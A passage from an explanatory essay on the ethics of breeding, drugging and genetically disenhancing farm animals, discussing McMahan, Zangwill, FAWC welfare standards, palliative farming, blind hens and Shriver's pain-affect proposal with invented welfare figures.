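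Many people still think the farmer chose wrongly. They have to explain why, given that no bird has a complaint.

They can reply that we should compare the outcomes, whoever exists in them. A thousand sturdy birds at +5 is a better outcome than a thousand heavy birds at +1, even though they are different birds. But suppose the heavy breed needs so little food and space that the farmer could keep 6,000 of them. Their welfare would add up to 6,000 units a day, compared with 5,000 for the sturdy birds. Someone who compares totals would prefer the heavy breed, while someone who compares averages would prefer the sturdy one. So this reply gives a clear answer only when the number of animals is the same.

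Critics could instead blame the farmer for not caring enough to prevent pain that could easily have been avoided. This explains why we might think badly of the farmer, but not why the choice would seem regrettable even if the farmer had made an honest mistake about the breeds. Belshaw makes the related point that it makes no difference to a dying pig whether the farmer enjoys killing it.

The remaining option is to deny that the farmer did anything wrong. This is consistent, but it implies that the farmer had no reason, as far as the birds were concerned, to choose the sturdy breed even if it cost nothing extra. It also implies that the breeder of flat-faced dogs did nothing wrong even if the puppies' lives were barely worth living, which is hard to believe. When the same number of animals would exist either way, the best explanation of what is wrong with the farmer's choice seems to be that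 it led to a worse outcome.

A rule for breeders could avoid some of these difficulties. Yeates (2011), in *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, considers the principle that nobody should create an animal unless they can reasonably expect it to have a life worth living. The breed must be capable of such a life, and the surroundings must suit the breed. If no known way of keeping a strain of chicken meets this standard, farmers shouldn't keep that strain. But the rule permits both the sturdy breed and the heavy one.

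### What a breeder owes an animal afterwards

A heavy bird with a life worth living has no claim against the farmer for creating it, because it could not have had a better start by being born into the other breed. It may still have claims about how the farmer treats it. If the farmer lets the litter get wet and the bird develops sores, that same bird is worse off than it would have been on dry litter.

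McMahan applies this reasoning to "benign carnivorism", in which farmers give animals contented lives and then kill them painlessly. He argues that giving an animal life doesn't entitle anyone to take it away, or parents would be entitled to kill their children. Creating a dependent animal gives the farmer a duty to look after it. A farmer who can't provide that care should avoid breeding the animal, rather than breed it and then abandon or kill it.

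He objects that the animal's interest in living outweighs people's interest in eating it, though he doesn't think that animals have the same right to life as people. He imagines an animal that provides one meal each for twenty people. They gain only the difference between eating meat and eating a good plant-based meal, while the animal loses years of meals and other pleasures.

Suppose 20 people eat an animal and each gains 1 unit, while the animal loses 500. McMahan gives an animal's future less weight because the animal has only a weak psychological connection to it. Even if we discount the loss by 90%, it is still 50, which is more than the 20 units the people gain. But a steer provides hundreds of meals. If it fed 500 people, they would gain 500 units, which is more than the discounted loss of 50. On these invented figures, McMahan's argument would protect a small animal but not a steer,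 unless the steer lost much more or people gained much less from eating it.

Belshaw would reject the calculation because he thinks a painless death isn't bad for an animal in a way that matters. He says trees also have a survival instinct, but we don't think we have a reason to stop them dying. McMahan points out that people put their pets through painful treatment to save their lives, which makes sense only if future pleasures are worth something to the animal. A tree has no future pleasures. McMahan's point seems a good reason to think that a happy animal loses something when it dies, even if it has no plans.

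Godfrey-Smith accepts that a farmer can always decide to spare an animal, but thinks we can also judge the whole plan of breeding, raising and killing it. McMahan replies that a good plan can include a wrong act. It might be permissible to threaten nuclear retaliation to deter an attack, but if the threat failed, carrying it out would be wrong because it would kill millions of people for no purpose. The comparison isn't exact, because killing a farm animal does serve a purpose. Still, a farmer needs a reason for killing the animal when the time comes, and the pleasant years it has had don't make its future less valuable.

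The philosopher Nick Zangwill thinks McMahan is wrong to ignore the past. He argues that people have a duty to eat animals that have good lives, such as sheep that graze outdoors in New Zealand, because meat-eating has benefited both people and animals for thousands of years. He compares this with the duty to look after elderly parents, which depends on what they did for us. He doesn't extend the duty to eating factory-farmed animals if their lives are bad.

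Zangwill imagines a sheep that can suddenly reason and speak, and protests that it doesn't want to die. He would tell it that it is a free rider, because it has enjoyed a life it owes to meat-eating, and if every sheep escaped slaughter, there would be no later generations to enjoy such lives.

But a free rider usually has some choice about taking part, and the sheep had none, as Salt said of the pig. The comparison with parents doesn't help much either, because children owe care to the people who cared for them, whereas Zangwill thinks we owe it to sheep to eat them. Even if the sheep owed us its life, we could waive the debt.

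Zangwill could say that sparing every sheep would end the practice. He also needs to explain why that would be bad, since sheep that never exist can't miss anything. He argues that the existence of happy sheep is good even if it isn't better for any particular sheep. McMahan gives little or no weight to an animal's expected happiness as a reason to create it, because we don't think people must have children just because the children would be happy. Someone who thinks the chicken farmer should choose the sturdy breed already accepts that one outcome can be better without being better for anyone. They can still reject Zangwill's view if they think this matters only when choosing which animals to create, not whether to create any.

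McMahan also considers animals whose genes would make them die painlessly at the age when their meat tastes best. Farmers wouldn't have to kill them, and no individual animal could have lived longer, so his objection to slaughter doesn't apply. He finds it hard to see what would be wrong with the practice. But it seems wrong to create people who would die at fifty so that others could use their organs, even if their lives were good and nobody took an organ without consent. McMahan can't fully explain why, so he isn't sure that creating the animals would be permissible.

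### A life worth living and a good life

The Farm Animal Welfare Council's *FAWC Report on Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009) proposed that every British farm animal should have "a life worth living" and that a growing number should have "a good life". The Agricultural Policy Analysis Center's *Farm Animal Welfare Council* (2015) quotes the report's definitions. In a life worth living, good experiences outweigh bad ones, and any suffering is necessary, proportionate and minimal. An animal below this standard would "literally be better off dead" unless someone quickly improves its life.

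The report gives the example of a lamb that a farmer castrates without anaesthetic. If the lamb's welfare is −20 a day for three days, then +2 a day for 150 days at pasture, and −30 on the final day of transport and slaughter, its lifetime total is −60 + 300 − 30 = +210. The figures are invented, but they show how a life can be worth living despite some very bad days.

Yeates points out that an animal's life can be good on balance even if some of its suffering was unnecessary or could have been reduced. Someone could give bulls several pleasant years and then make them fight in a cruel spectacle. The bulls might still have lives worth living, but the cruelty would be wrong.

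Requiring every animal to have a life worth living can also favour a system that is worse for most animals. In an example based on one from Yeates, 100 caged hens each average +1 a day. On a free-range farm, 90 hens average +10, but ten that never go outside suffer from parasites and pecking and average −5. The free-range hens have a daily total of 850, compared with 100 for the caged hens, but the requirement favours the cages because ten of the free-range hens don't have lives worth living.

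A good life must be well above this minimum. The council's requirements for it include normal behaviour, choices in the animal's surroundings, opportunities for "comfort, pleasure, interest and confidence", and excellent care.

A pig might spend its days eating and dozing in deep straw, never bored and averaging +3 a day. A hedonist would say this life is worth living, and would call it a good life if the pig felt good enough. If welfare also includes agency or meaning, the same life can be worth living but not be a good one, because the pig does so little.

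A perfectionist could go further and say that wasting the pig's capacities is bad for it, not just the absence of something good. If this badness is worth −4 a day, the pig's average falls to −1, and its life isn't worth living. But this implies that a contented pig would be better off dead, which few people would accept, so it is more plausible to count idleness as a missing good.

Counting goods other than feelings as part of welfare can also make it easier for a life to be worth living. Suppose a sow raises her piglets through a hard winter and her feelings average −1 a day. A hedonist would say this period is bad for her overall. But if raising piglets is worth another +2 a day to her, apart from how it feels, the period is good for her overall. A whole life with more bad feeling than good could be worth living for the same reason, which could affect how we judge the lives of wild animals.

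### The effect of early slaughter

Farmers usually slaughter pigs and chickens when they are only months or weeks old, as TABLE notes. The council's definitions place no explicit value on how long an animal lives. *Education, Communication and Knowledge Application in Relation to Farm Animal Welfare* (2011), from the council's successor, the Farm Animal Welfare Committee, discusses the disagreement about this. Many people think it is common sense that a healthy animal loses out if it dies early. Others think it loses very little, because it can't imagine its future as people can.

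For a hedonist, an early death makes a happy life less good without making it bad. Yeates gives the example of chickens that live generally pleasant lives until farmers kill them at 32 days, but that would suffer if they lived beyond 60. If such a bird averages +5 a day, its life is worth 160 units, and killing it at 32 days deprives it of the 140 more it would have had by day 60 at the same average. If each day after the 60th would have negative value, killing it at 60 days would benefit it. That doesn't excuse choosing a breed that can't grow old comfortably when a healthier one is available.

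Whether an early death prevents a *good* life depends on whether a good life requires only high average welfare or a large total. The chicken could have high average welfare over 32 days, but that may not be long enough for a large total.

A desire theorist judges an animal's life by whether it gets what it wants. Death can't frustrate plans a chicken doesn't have, but it prevents the chicken from wanting and getting other things later. Early slaughter matters more if a good life requires using adult capacities. A pig that dies at six months may have explored and played, but it had no chance to raise young. On a view that includes agency or meaning, its short life can be worth living, but the farmer has taken away much of what could have made it good.

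## Would drugs that keep farmed animals content make their lives good?

A farmer could try to give animals good lives by changing how they feel rather than their surroundings. In *#8*, his podcast interview with Lewis Bollard, Robert Wiblin (2017) asked whether people could breed farm animals that are "constantly ecstatic", as if on heroin, and then consider factory farming a solved problem. He mentioned heroin only as a comparison, but the same question applies to drugging animals.

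Bollard said that a pure utilitarian would accept such animals, but this is true only of utilitarians who are also hedonists. He expected many other people to object, especially if the animals felt good in terrible conditions.

Wiblin suggested that breeders could select the happiest birds, but noted that they would be selecting the birds that seem happiest, and after enough generations the birds might seem happy without being happy. Drugs raise the same problem, because a sedated hen that sits quietly may be content or merely drowsy. Bollard thought it would be simpler to let birds perch and dustbathe, or to grow meat without growing a bird's mind. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will produce ecstatic chickens, but they don't show that such chickens would have bad lives.

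### The argument for wireheading chickens

Wireheading means making someone feel better by acting directly on the brain, originally through an electrode. *Wirehead your Chickens*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that people who want to reduce suffering on farms try similar methods. These include numbing chickens with injections, breeding them with smaller brains, amputating body parts that would hurt later, and breeding animals that enjoy pain or want to be eaten, like the cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The post argues that people reject these ideas because they wouldn't accept them for themselves, which means they care about "a human proxy for animal suffering" instead of the suffering itself.

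One commenter restated the argument this way: if the reason to improve farms is to reduce total suffering, then wireheading chickens is an even better way to do it. Someone can accept this without wanting chickens to be wireheaded if they think that suffering isn't all that matters. Several commenters thought so and mentioned pleasure, health, autonomy and rights, and one pointed out that caring about these things isn't a bias.

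Even a hedonist could object to some of the suggestions. A chicken with a smaller brain might suffer less but also enjoy less, and a chicken without legs can't walk to anything it likes. The post's author replied that the aim was honesty, and that people who campaign against suffering but care just as much about other things should say so. That request is reasonable but much weaker than the post's title.

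The conditional also depends on costs. Bollard estimated that campaigns for cage-free eggs kept at least 150 hens out of cages for a year for every dollar spent. If leaving the cage spares a hen 1 unit of suffering a year and wireheading would spare her 10, a dollar spent on promoting wireheading would have to reach more than 15 hens to do more good. Nobody knows whether it could, so even someone who cares only about suffering may have reason to prefer ordinary reforms.

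Another commenter proposed asking whether the animal would want the change if it understood it beforehand. An ordinary chicken presumably wouldn't choose to lose its legs. But a chicken can't understand what having a smaller brain would be like, so asking what it would want if it could understand raises the same problem as Browning's ideally rational parrot. The test works better for painkillers, because a lame bird can learn what a drug does and then choose whether to eat it.

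### Electrodes, wanting and liking

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to send a small current into them. With the electrode in certain places, the rats pressed hundreds of times an hour. One pressed more than 7,500 times in 12 hours, but almost stopped when the experimenters turned off the current. In later experiments, rats crossed a painful electrified grid to reach such a lever. Some rats that had access to food and the lever for only one hour a day pressed the lever instead of eating, and starved.

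The rats' lever-pressing shows that they wanted the current, but not that they enjoyed it. Kent Berridge's work on dopamine suggests that wanting something is different from enjoying it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the electrodes had reached the brain's "pleasure centres", as many people concluded. If they had, a wire might be enough to give a chicken a blissful life.

In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein studied rats that ate more when a current flowed through an electrode in the hypothalamus. The current didn't make the rats show more signs of enjoyment, such as licking their lips, when they tasted sugar. If anything, they showed more signs of dislike. The current seems to have made them want food more without making them like it more.

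People can also seek stimulation that does them little good. In 1986 doctors described a woman who had an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain. It gave her erotic sensations, but also anxiety. She used it all day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. At times she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

Olds and Milner's rats may still have felt pleasure, but a chicken could keep returning to drugged feed out of compulsion, without feeling bliss. Opioids can increase enjoyment, but their effects depend on where in the brain they act. Berridge and Susana Peciña found a spot of about a cubic millimetre in rats' brains where an opioid made sugar more enjoyable. In nearby tissue, the same drug made the rats eat more sugar without enjoying it more. A drug in a chicken's feed would reach its whole brain, so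 researchers couldn't assume that it would produce bliss.

### Palliative farming

In *Palliative Farming*, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Katrien Devolder make the more modest suggestion that farmers could add drugs that relieve pain and distress to the feed of broilers, the chickens raised for meat. They compare many farm animals to dying patients. Doctors usually limit opioids to avoid dependence, but in palliative care they give increasing doses and let patients die dependent on the drugs, because the patients won't live long enough to go through withdrawal. Broilers often suffer a great deal and live for less than six weeks, although chickens can live for more than five years.

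Vets have offered palliative care to pets since the early 2000s, and the drugs are cheap. Moen and Devolder give production costs per standard human dose of $0.065 for morphine, $0.014 for diazepam (which reduces anxiety) and $0.009 for ibuprofen.

A chicken needs much less of a drug than a person, but may need it more often. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens’ performance* (Hothersall, Caplen and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which injected butorphanol, an opioid, stayed at a probably effective level in broilers for about two hours. If a 2 kg bird needs one thirty-fifth of a 70 kg person's dose of morphine 12 times a day, and the human dose costs $0.065, the drug costs 12 × $0.065 ÷ 35, or about 2 cents a day and 22 cents for the last ten days of the bird's life. This estimate is rough because morphine in feed may act quite differently from injected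 butorphanol.

Animals also develop tolerance to opioids, so a dose that works in the first week may do little by the fifth. Moen and Devolder reply that people can keep increasing the dose for several months, which is longer than a broiler lives. The reply doesn't cover breeding sows, which Bollard says live for three or four years, so the comparison with a dying patient fits only their last few months.

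The comparison is imperfect for broilers too. A dying patient takes morphine at the end of a life lived mostly without it, but a broiler could be on drugs from hatching to slaughter. The argument about withdrawal works better for animals with shorter lives, but those animals would also spend a larger share of their lives drugged.

### Do drugs relieve lame chickens' pain?

Breeders have selected broilers for such rapid growth that many go lame. In the experiments reported in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens* (Danbury, 2000), birds chose between feeds of two colours, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller like ibuprofen. The birds had already learned to tell the feeds apart. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and it made up the largest share of the diet in the lamest birds. Taste alone can't easily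 explain this, since it should have attracted sound birds just as much.

Moen and Devolder cite this finding as evidence that chickens can choose a suitable dose for themselves, but Hothersall and colleagues note that a 2011 study failed to replicate it.

Carprofen also seems to help lame birds walk. In *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens*, sound birds took about 11 seconds to finish an obstacle course, whether or not they received the drug. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without carprofen and 18 with it. This suggests that walking hurt them less, although *Thermal Nociceptive Threshold Testing Detects Altered Sensory Processing in Broiler Chickens* notes that an anti-inflammatory drug might improve a bird's movement by reducing inflammation without reducing its pain.

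Opioids relieve pain without reducing inflammation, so Hothersall and colleagues compared the opioid butorphanol with two anti-inflammatory drugs. In one test, they stood chickens in shallow water, which chickens dislike sitting in, and timed how long the birds stayed on their feet. Lame birds stood longer after either anti-inflammatory drug than after an injection of salt water, but butorphanol made no difference. In another test, birds had to step over a barrier to get between their food and water. None of the drugs made lame birds cross more often. In the first two hours, birds that weren't lame crossed 2.5 times on average after butorphanol and 4.9 times after salt water, apparently because the opioid made them sleepy.

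An experiment with laying hens gives better evidence about how an opioid feels. In *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013) gave butorphanol to 35 hens with broken breastbones and 12 without. Each hen received the drug in one place and salt water in another. The injured hens came to prefer the place where they got the drug, but the uninjured hens didn't. So the drug was probably rewarding because it relieved pain.

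Butorphanol may even make some birds feel worse. *Low atmospheric pressure system for stunning broiler chickens* reported that the drug slightly changed how broilers behaved during this method of stunning before slaughter, and suggested that sedation or dysphoria, an unpleasant mood, might be the reason. So there is some evidence that drugs can relieve chickens' pain, but none here that a drug can keep a healthy chicken blissful for weeks.

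### The difference between relief and bliss

A painkiller removes something bad, while a drug that causes bliss adds something good. Suppose a lame broiler averages −6 units of welfare a day over a 42-day life, and a painkiller raises this to −1. The bird's lifetime total rises by 210 units but is still −42, so a hedonist would say the drug has made a bad life much less bad, not good. If the drug removed all suffering but the bird never enjoyed anything, the total would be zero.

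Pain relief also interferes less with an animal's response to its surroundings than a drug that keeps it ecstatic does. A bird whose leg no longer hurts can still enjoy straw, dislike crowding and fear a dog, whereas one that feels ecstatic whatever happens gains nothing from the straw and may not notice that it is injured. Even ordinary painkillers carry some risk of making an injury worse, because pain stops an animal from putting weight on a damaged leg.

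Most painkillers don't treat boredom or hunger, so a farmer might add a sedative to relieve those too. Moen and Devolder quote the animal scientist Joy Mench, who noted that more tryptophan in the diet can reduce aggression in birds on restricted feed, probably partly by making them less hungry. At high enough doses, such treatments could leave an animal indifferent to nearly everything. No sharp line separates relief from sedation, but a farmer could check whether a treatment makes the animal more or less active.

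### Knowledge, nature and rights

The philosopher Arianna Ferrari thinks it is paternalistic to alter animals on the assumption that humans know what is good for them. Moen and Devolder answer that humans must know something about this, or they would have no reason to ban bare cages either. Their reply seems right about severe pain but is less convincing about bliss, since people disagree about whether bliss is enough for a good life.

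If welfare depends on an animal's nature, a drug's effect matters as much as its purpose. Moen and Devolder contrast a broiler drugged only towards the end of its life, to make transport and slaughter less painful, with a cow drugged so heavily that she no longer cares when the farmer takes her newborn calf. The first drug changes little in the chicken's natural life, but the second removes the cow's attachment to her calf. Moen and Devolder add that pain can also prevent natural behaviour, for instance by making animals aggressive, so a drug that relieves it could improve their social lives. Farmers can also adjust the dose or stop the treatment if it goes wrong, which they cannot do with a genetic change.

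Defenders of animal rights can point out that doctors give palliative care when they can't cure the patient, whereas people could end factory farming. A farmer who drugs a suffering chicken is treating suffering that the farmer caused. Moen and Devolder reply that running a palliative farm might be wrong even if it is right to persuade existing farms to become palliative. Someone who can't stop a wrong may still be right to reduce the suffering it causes. They add that anyone who rejects painkillers on these grounds should presumably also oppose laws that require anaesthetic when farmers castrate piglets, which few people would.

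This answers the charge that every reform involves complicity in wrongdoing. It doesn't give farmers an excuse to use drugs when they have better options, such as providing more space or keeping a breed that doesn't go lame.

### Residues, theft and the future of farming

People who eat meat from drugged animals might consume traces of the drugs. Moen and Devolder think the effect would be small, and note that people already accept residues of antimicrobial drugs, which can contribute to antibiotic resistance. They concede that heavy meat-eaters might develop some tolerance and need slightly larger doses of painkillers, but think this could be acceptable if it spares billions of animals from suffering. Researchers would have to measure the residues to judge whether it is. People might also steal opioids from farms, so Moen and Devolder suggest mixing the drugs into feed at low concentrations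 in secure factories. They accept that theft or environmental damage could still rule out the idea.

Another worry is that drugs would make bad farming acceptable and so prolong it. One commenter on *Wirehead your Chickens* said that animal charities had avoided research on opioids partly because they feared giving people an excuse. In the interview with Wiblin, Bollard described a scientist who had asked students at a demonstration farm in Iowa about the crates that confined its pregnant sows. The students approved of the crates because the sows didn't have to worry about the weather or go short of food or water. People could defend a crowded shed in the same way by saying that the chickens feel no pain.

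Moen and Devolder think drugs could have the opposite effect, because a farm that needs palliative care for its animals is plainly harming them. They mention a Belgian prisoner whose request for euthanasia some ethicists supported, partly because of the inhumane conditions in his prison. The outrage pushed the government to improve conditions for prisoners. Similarly, Farmers Weekly's *Call to end intensive poultry farming* (2000) reports that the charity Compassion in World Farming responded to the research on lame chickens and painkillers by calling for a ban on intensive poultry farming. But the campaigners were reacting to evidence of untreated pain, and people might be less shocked once farmers treated it routinely.

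The better the drugs work, the longer they could delay the end of intensive farming before doing more harm than good. Suppose that intensive farming would end in 10 years without drugs and causes 100 units of suffering a year, or 1,000 in total. If drugs removed 40% of the suffering, farming would cause 60 units a year and would take about 16.7 years to reach the same total. The drugs would therefore reduce total suffering only if they delayed the end by less than about 6.7 years. Nobody can predict the delay with any confidence, but on this calculation drugs that relieve most of the suffering are easier to justify than drugs that relieve only a little.

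### What each theory implies

Theories of welfare agree much more about relief than about bliss.

| Theory | Relief from pain | Lifelong bliss from a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good for the animal | Good, if the animal really feels it |
| Desire theory | Good, because the animal wants the pain to stop | Depends on what the animal still wants and whether it gets it |
| Perfectionism | Good if it helps the animal use its capacities | Not enough for a good life, and bad if it stops the animal using them |
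| Meaning-based views | Useful if it lets the animal do something worthwhile | Adds no meaning, and may remove some |

Olds and Milner's rats are a problem for simple desire theory. If a rat strongly wants bursts of current and gets hundreds of them an hour, the theory seems to imply that the rat is doing extremely well, even if it enjoys none of them. A desire theorist could discount wants that an electrode or a drug creates. But breeding and upbringing also shape what animals want, so the theorist would need to explain why those wants count. A hedonist avoids this problem but has to find out whether the rat feels any pleasure.

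Perfectionists can welcome a painkiller that lets a lame bird walk and still object to an opioid that makes a healthy bird sleepy. On Purves and Delon's account of meaning, a drug that eases a hen's pain while she raises chicks helps her do something worthwhile. A drug that makes a cow indifferent to the calf she has been separated from removes her reason to care for it, although the separation already prevents her from doing so.

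Someone can therefore deny that bliss makes a life good and still support pain relief, because they can think that pain is bad for an animal and that a good life needs more than pleasure or the absence of pain. Most people would give morphine to a dying friend but wouldn't want to spend their own lives on it, as if in the experience machine.

Whether a drug improves an animal's life depends on what the animal would otherwise have. A lame broiler in a bare shed can't forage with or without a painkiller, so the drug spares it pain and takes almost nothing away. Moving the bird to an orchard or replacing the breed with a sturdier one would be better, if the farmer could do either. But if the bird will stay in the shed until slaughter, withholding the painkiller would leave it in pain and still unable to forage. A healthy bird already living in an orchard has no pain to relieve, so a drug that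 made it too sleepy to forage would deprive it of that activity without sparing it any pain.

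## Should animals be engineered so that confinement does not trouble them?

Farmers who drug hens have to drug every new flock, but breeders could instead change the hens themselves. Philosophers use "disenhancement" to mean breeding or engineering animals to lack a capacity so that they suffer less in the conditions people keep them in. Their usual example is a strain of chickens blinded by a chance mutation.

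### What blind hens gain and lose

Ali compared blind and sighted hens of this strain over two months in *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (1983), and published the results with K. M. Cheng in 1985. The hens were kept in flocks of two sizes, with either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres of space per bird. The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs, each needed 44.1 grams less feed a day, and crowding affected their performance less.

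These figures concern production, and a hen can lay well while feeling terrible. To assess welfare, Ali scored feather pecking and damage to the hens' combs, counted white blood cells, measured the stress hormone corticosterone and weighed the adrenal glands. The blind hens had better plumage and less damaged combs. Ali took the results as a whole as circumstantial evidence of less stress, but according to Sandøe and colleagues, the physiological measures didn't show this. So the case for better welfare rests mainly on fewer injuries. Even the more crowded hens each had more than the 750 square centimetres that EU rules require in enriched cages, so the experiment can't show how blind hens would cope with tighter crowding.

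Later experiments were less favourable. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. Hocking, Haldane and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch*, compared sighted birds with birds that were blind from hatching and birds that went blind later. According to Sandøe and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, blind birds gathered in groups less and were less likely to do the same thing as their companions at the same time. Sighted adults spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6% for those that went blind later and 8.2% for those blind from hatching. Blind birds also bumped into things, walked in circles and pecked at the air. Blind chicks had trouble finding food, and in one experiment nearly 30%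 of those blind from hatching died, compared with 4% of sighted chicks.

Sandøe and colleagues conclude that blind hens probably fare worse than similar sighted hens. They suggest that blindness looked beneficial in a 1985 experiment because the sighted hens pecked one another so much. Suppose sighted hens average −4 units of welfare a day in a flock with severe pecking and +1 in a calm flock, while blind hens average −2 in either. Blindness would then raise average welfare by 2 units in the first flock and lower it by 3 in the second, whereas calming the first flock would raise its sighted hens' average by 5.

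However, the later experiments used different mutations. *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear*, a preprint from August 2026, returned to Ali's strain and reported that the blind birds weighed as much as the sighted ones, and that blind chicks quickly found food and water by walking in circles. Sandøe and colleagues count circling as abnormal behaviour, but for these chicks it may have been a sensible way to search.

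The preprint's main experiment tested fear in 360 birds by holding each one on its back and letting go, since frightened chickens tend to stay still. Blind birds needed more attempts than sighted birds before they stayed still (1.58 on average, against 1.31) and generally got up sooner. They may have been less afraid because they couldn't see the experimenter. But the mutation may also act directly on the brain and suppress this reaction, in which case a blind bird could be just as frightened and still get up sooner.

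### Do blind hens show that more than welfare matters?

John Webster, who helped write the Five Freedoms, has used blind hens to argue against utilitarianism. Sandøe and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. If only welfare matters, any change that makes farmed hens fare better is an improvement on current farming.
2. Breeding blind hens would make them fare better.
3. Breeding blind hens would not be an improvement.
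4. So welfare isn't all that matters.

The later experiments cast doubt on step 2, but Sandøe and colleagues recognise that this is a matter of luck, because some other disenhancement might improve animals' welfare. They therefore also question step 3, since a change can be an improvement without being the right choice. Enriched cages, for instance, may be better than the alternatives available now, but someone could still oppose them because they delay a free-range system with equally low mortality. People who care only about welfare could oppose blind hens for the same reason, if a better solution is likely and the hens would delay it.

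Sandøe and colleagues think that if no better solution is coming and the altered hens do fare better, it is up to opponents to explain what is wrong with breeding them. This seems fair, but by "welfare" they mean how the hens feel. A perfectionist who thinks only welfare matters can reject step 2 even if blind hens feel better, because sight is one of the capacities that make a hen's life go well. The case is therefore a harder test for hedonism than for the view that only welfare matters.

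Desire theory has even more trouble than hedonism explaining what an engineered animal loses. Sandøe and colleagues point out that if breeders remove a preference that a hen would have enjoyed satisfying, a hedonist can count the missing pleasure as a loss. A desire theorist may see no loss, because the hen has no frustrated preference. The same problem arose with Browning's torpid tigers.

### Thompson's puzzle

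The philosopher Paul Thompson said in a 2001 radio interview that if what matters is how individual animals are doing, it would be more humane to keep blind chickens, which mind crowding less. Yet he said almost everyone he asks finds the idea "absolutely horrendous". He quotes the interview in his slides, *…Are Blind Chickens the Answer?*

*Valerie Racine's Commentary on "Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement"* summarises why the main theories of animal ethics don't easily explain this reaction. Utilitarians want less suffering, so they have a reason to support disenhancement if it works. Tom Regan's theory gives rights to animals that are "subjects of a life", but an animal engineered to have no consciousness wouldn't be one. A rights theorist can object to farming hens at all, but that objection applies equally to hens that can see.

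The reaction may be mistaken. Sandøe and colleagues note that a fact about what most people think can't by itself show that something is wrong. People may also be imagining a different act. Thompson anticipates the response "You advocate blinding chickens!?!" on a slide, but blinding a sighted hen takes away her sight, which a hen bred blind never had. Or people may doubt that blind hens would be happy, and the later experiments suggest that they would be right. To test whether they object to disenhancement itself, we would need to convince them that the animals fare better, and then ask again.

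### Rollin's rule

Rollin has no objection in principle to changing an animal's telos. Sandøe and colleagues quote him as writing that "what is sacred are the interests that follow from it". He proposed a principle of conservation of welfare for genetic engineering. As Shriver (2009) describes it in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, engineered animals should fare at least as well as their parent stock would have without the change, and ideally better.

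Blind hens break this rule if the later findings apply to them. The rule also forbids engineering animals to grow faster if they would suffer more as a result. But it compares animals only with their parent stock, which may already be badly off. If ordinary broilers average −6 a day and engineered ones average −5, the engineered birds pass, although their lives still contain more bad than good.

The comparison also depends on where the animals live. Suppose an ordinary pig's welfare would average −5 in a crowded shed and +4 on a good farm, and an engineered pig's would average +1 in the shed. The engineered pig in the shed is better off than its parents would be there, but worse off than they would be on the farm. Rollin's rule seems to permit engineering the pig if we treat the shed as fixed, but not if the farmer could realistically provide the good farm.

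### Removing the unpleasantness of pain

The philosopher Adam Shriver proposes engineering livestock so that pain doesn't bother them. Pain has a sensory dimension (its location, its intensity, and whether it is sharp or burning) and an affective dimension (how unpleasant it is). The two depend on different parts of the brain. People with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, report that they still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant. Morphine has a similar effect.

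Researchers can separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness in rats as well. If they repeatedly hurt a rat's sensitive paw in a dark chamber, the rat comes to prefer a light one. If they first damage its anterior cingulate cortex or give it morphine, the rat still pulls its paw away but doesn't come to prefer the light chamber.

Shriver describes two genetic changes in mice that might do the same thing permanently. Feng Wei and colleagues produced mice without the enzymes AC1 and AC8. These mice reacted normally to heat and pressure, but licked their paws much less in the hours after an injection of formalin, an irritant. Injecting the anterior cingulate with a drug that partly made up for the missing enzymes brought the licking back, which suggests that this region was responsible. Another team produced mice without the peptide P311, which also reacted normally to heat and pressure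 but didn't learn to avoid a place where they had received formalin.

This second result fits Shriver's interpretation but doesn't prove it. A mouse may return to the place because the pain didn't bother it, or because it failed to connect the pain with the place. Shriver accepts that altered animals might be worse at learning to avoid harm. He thinks this would matter less for sows and veal calves in small pens, where there is little to injure them. But Monsó and Hintze point out in *For their own good?* that most farmed animals live in groups and get into fights. Altered animals, like animals on painkillers, might also fail to rest an injured joint. If farmers had to confine animals more closely to keep them safe, the animals would lose pleasures as well as pains.

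Shriver argues from the premise that we should prevent unnecessary suffering when we can. Intensive farming causes a great deal of it, and too few people will give up meat to end it. If people would accept meat from animals that don't mind pain, and producing it isn't much of a burden, we should replace current livestock with such animals. Shriver considers this likely enough to justify more research, but not proven. Someone who thinks that farming violates animals' rights could agree, because if farming will continue anyway, those rights will be violated either way, and replacing the animals would at least prevent the suffering.

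Shriver's argument depends heavily on the assumption that farming will continue anyway. According to a Prindle Institute article, ideal theorists ask what people should do if everyone followed the correct moral theory, while non-ideal theorists ask what to do when many people won't. Shriver's argument is non-ideal in this sense, addressed to people who can't end intensive farming. It doesn't give a farmer who could improve the pens a reason to alter the pigs instead.

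How much the change would help also depends on what else makes the animals suffer. Suppose a confined sow's welfare averages −7 a day, with −2 from damaged joints and −5 from hunger, boredom and frustration. Removing only the unpleasantness of pain would still leave her at −5. Shriver notes that the anterior cingulate is also involved in anxiety, depression and social distress, so a change there might relieve some of these too. But he also worries that if such distress remained, people might treat the animals more carelessly because they mistakenly believed the animals couldn't suffer.

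Shriver later questioned the word "disenhancement" in *The Welfarist Account of Disenhancement as Applied to Nonhuman Animals* (2021), which proposes defining enhancement and disenhancement by how a change affects an animal's welfare. Under that definition, a change that improved a sow's life would be an enhancement even if it removed a capacity.

### What gene editing has achieved

Gene editing has so far removed particular causes of suffering, not the capacity to suffer. Farmers often burn or cut out calves' horn buds so that the animals won't injure one another or their handlers. Some breeds, such as Angus, are naturally hornless. In 2016 researchers reported that they had copied a natural variant for hornlessness into dairy cattle. American regulators later found that one of the bulls also carried bacterial DNA, which the editing had introduced by accident.

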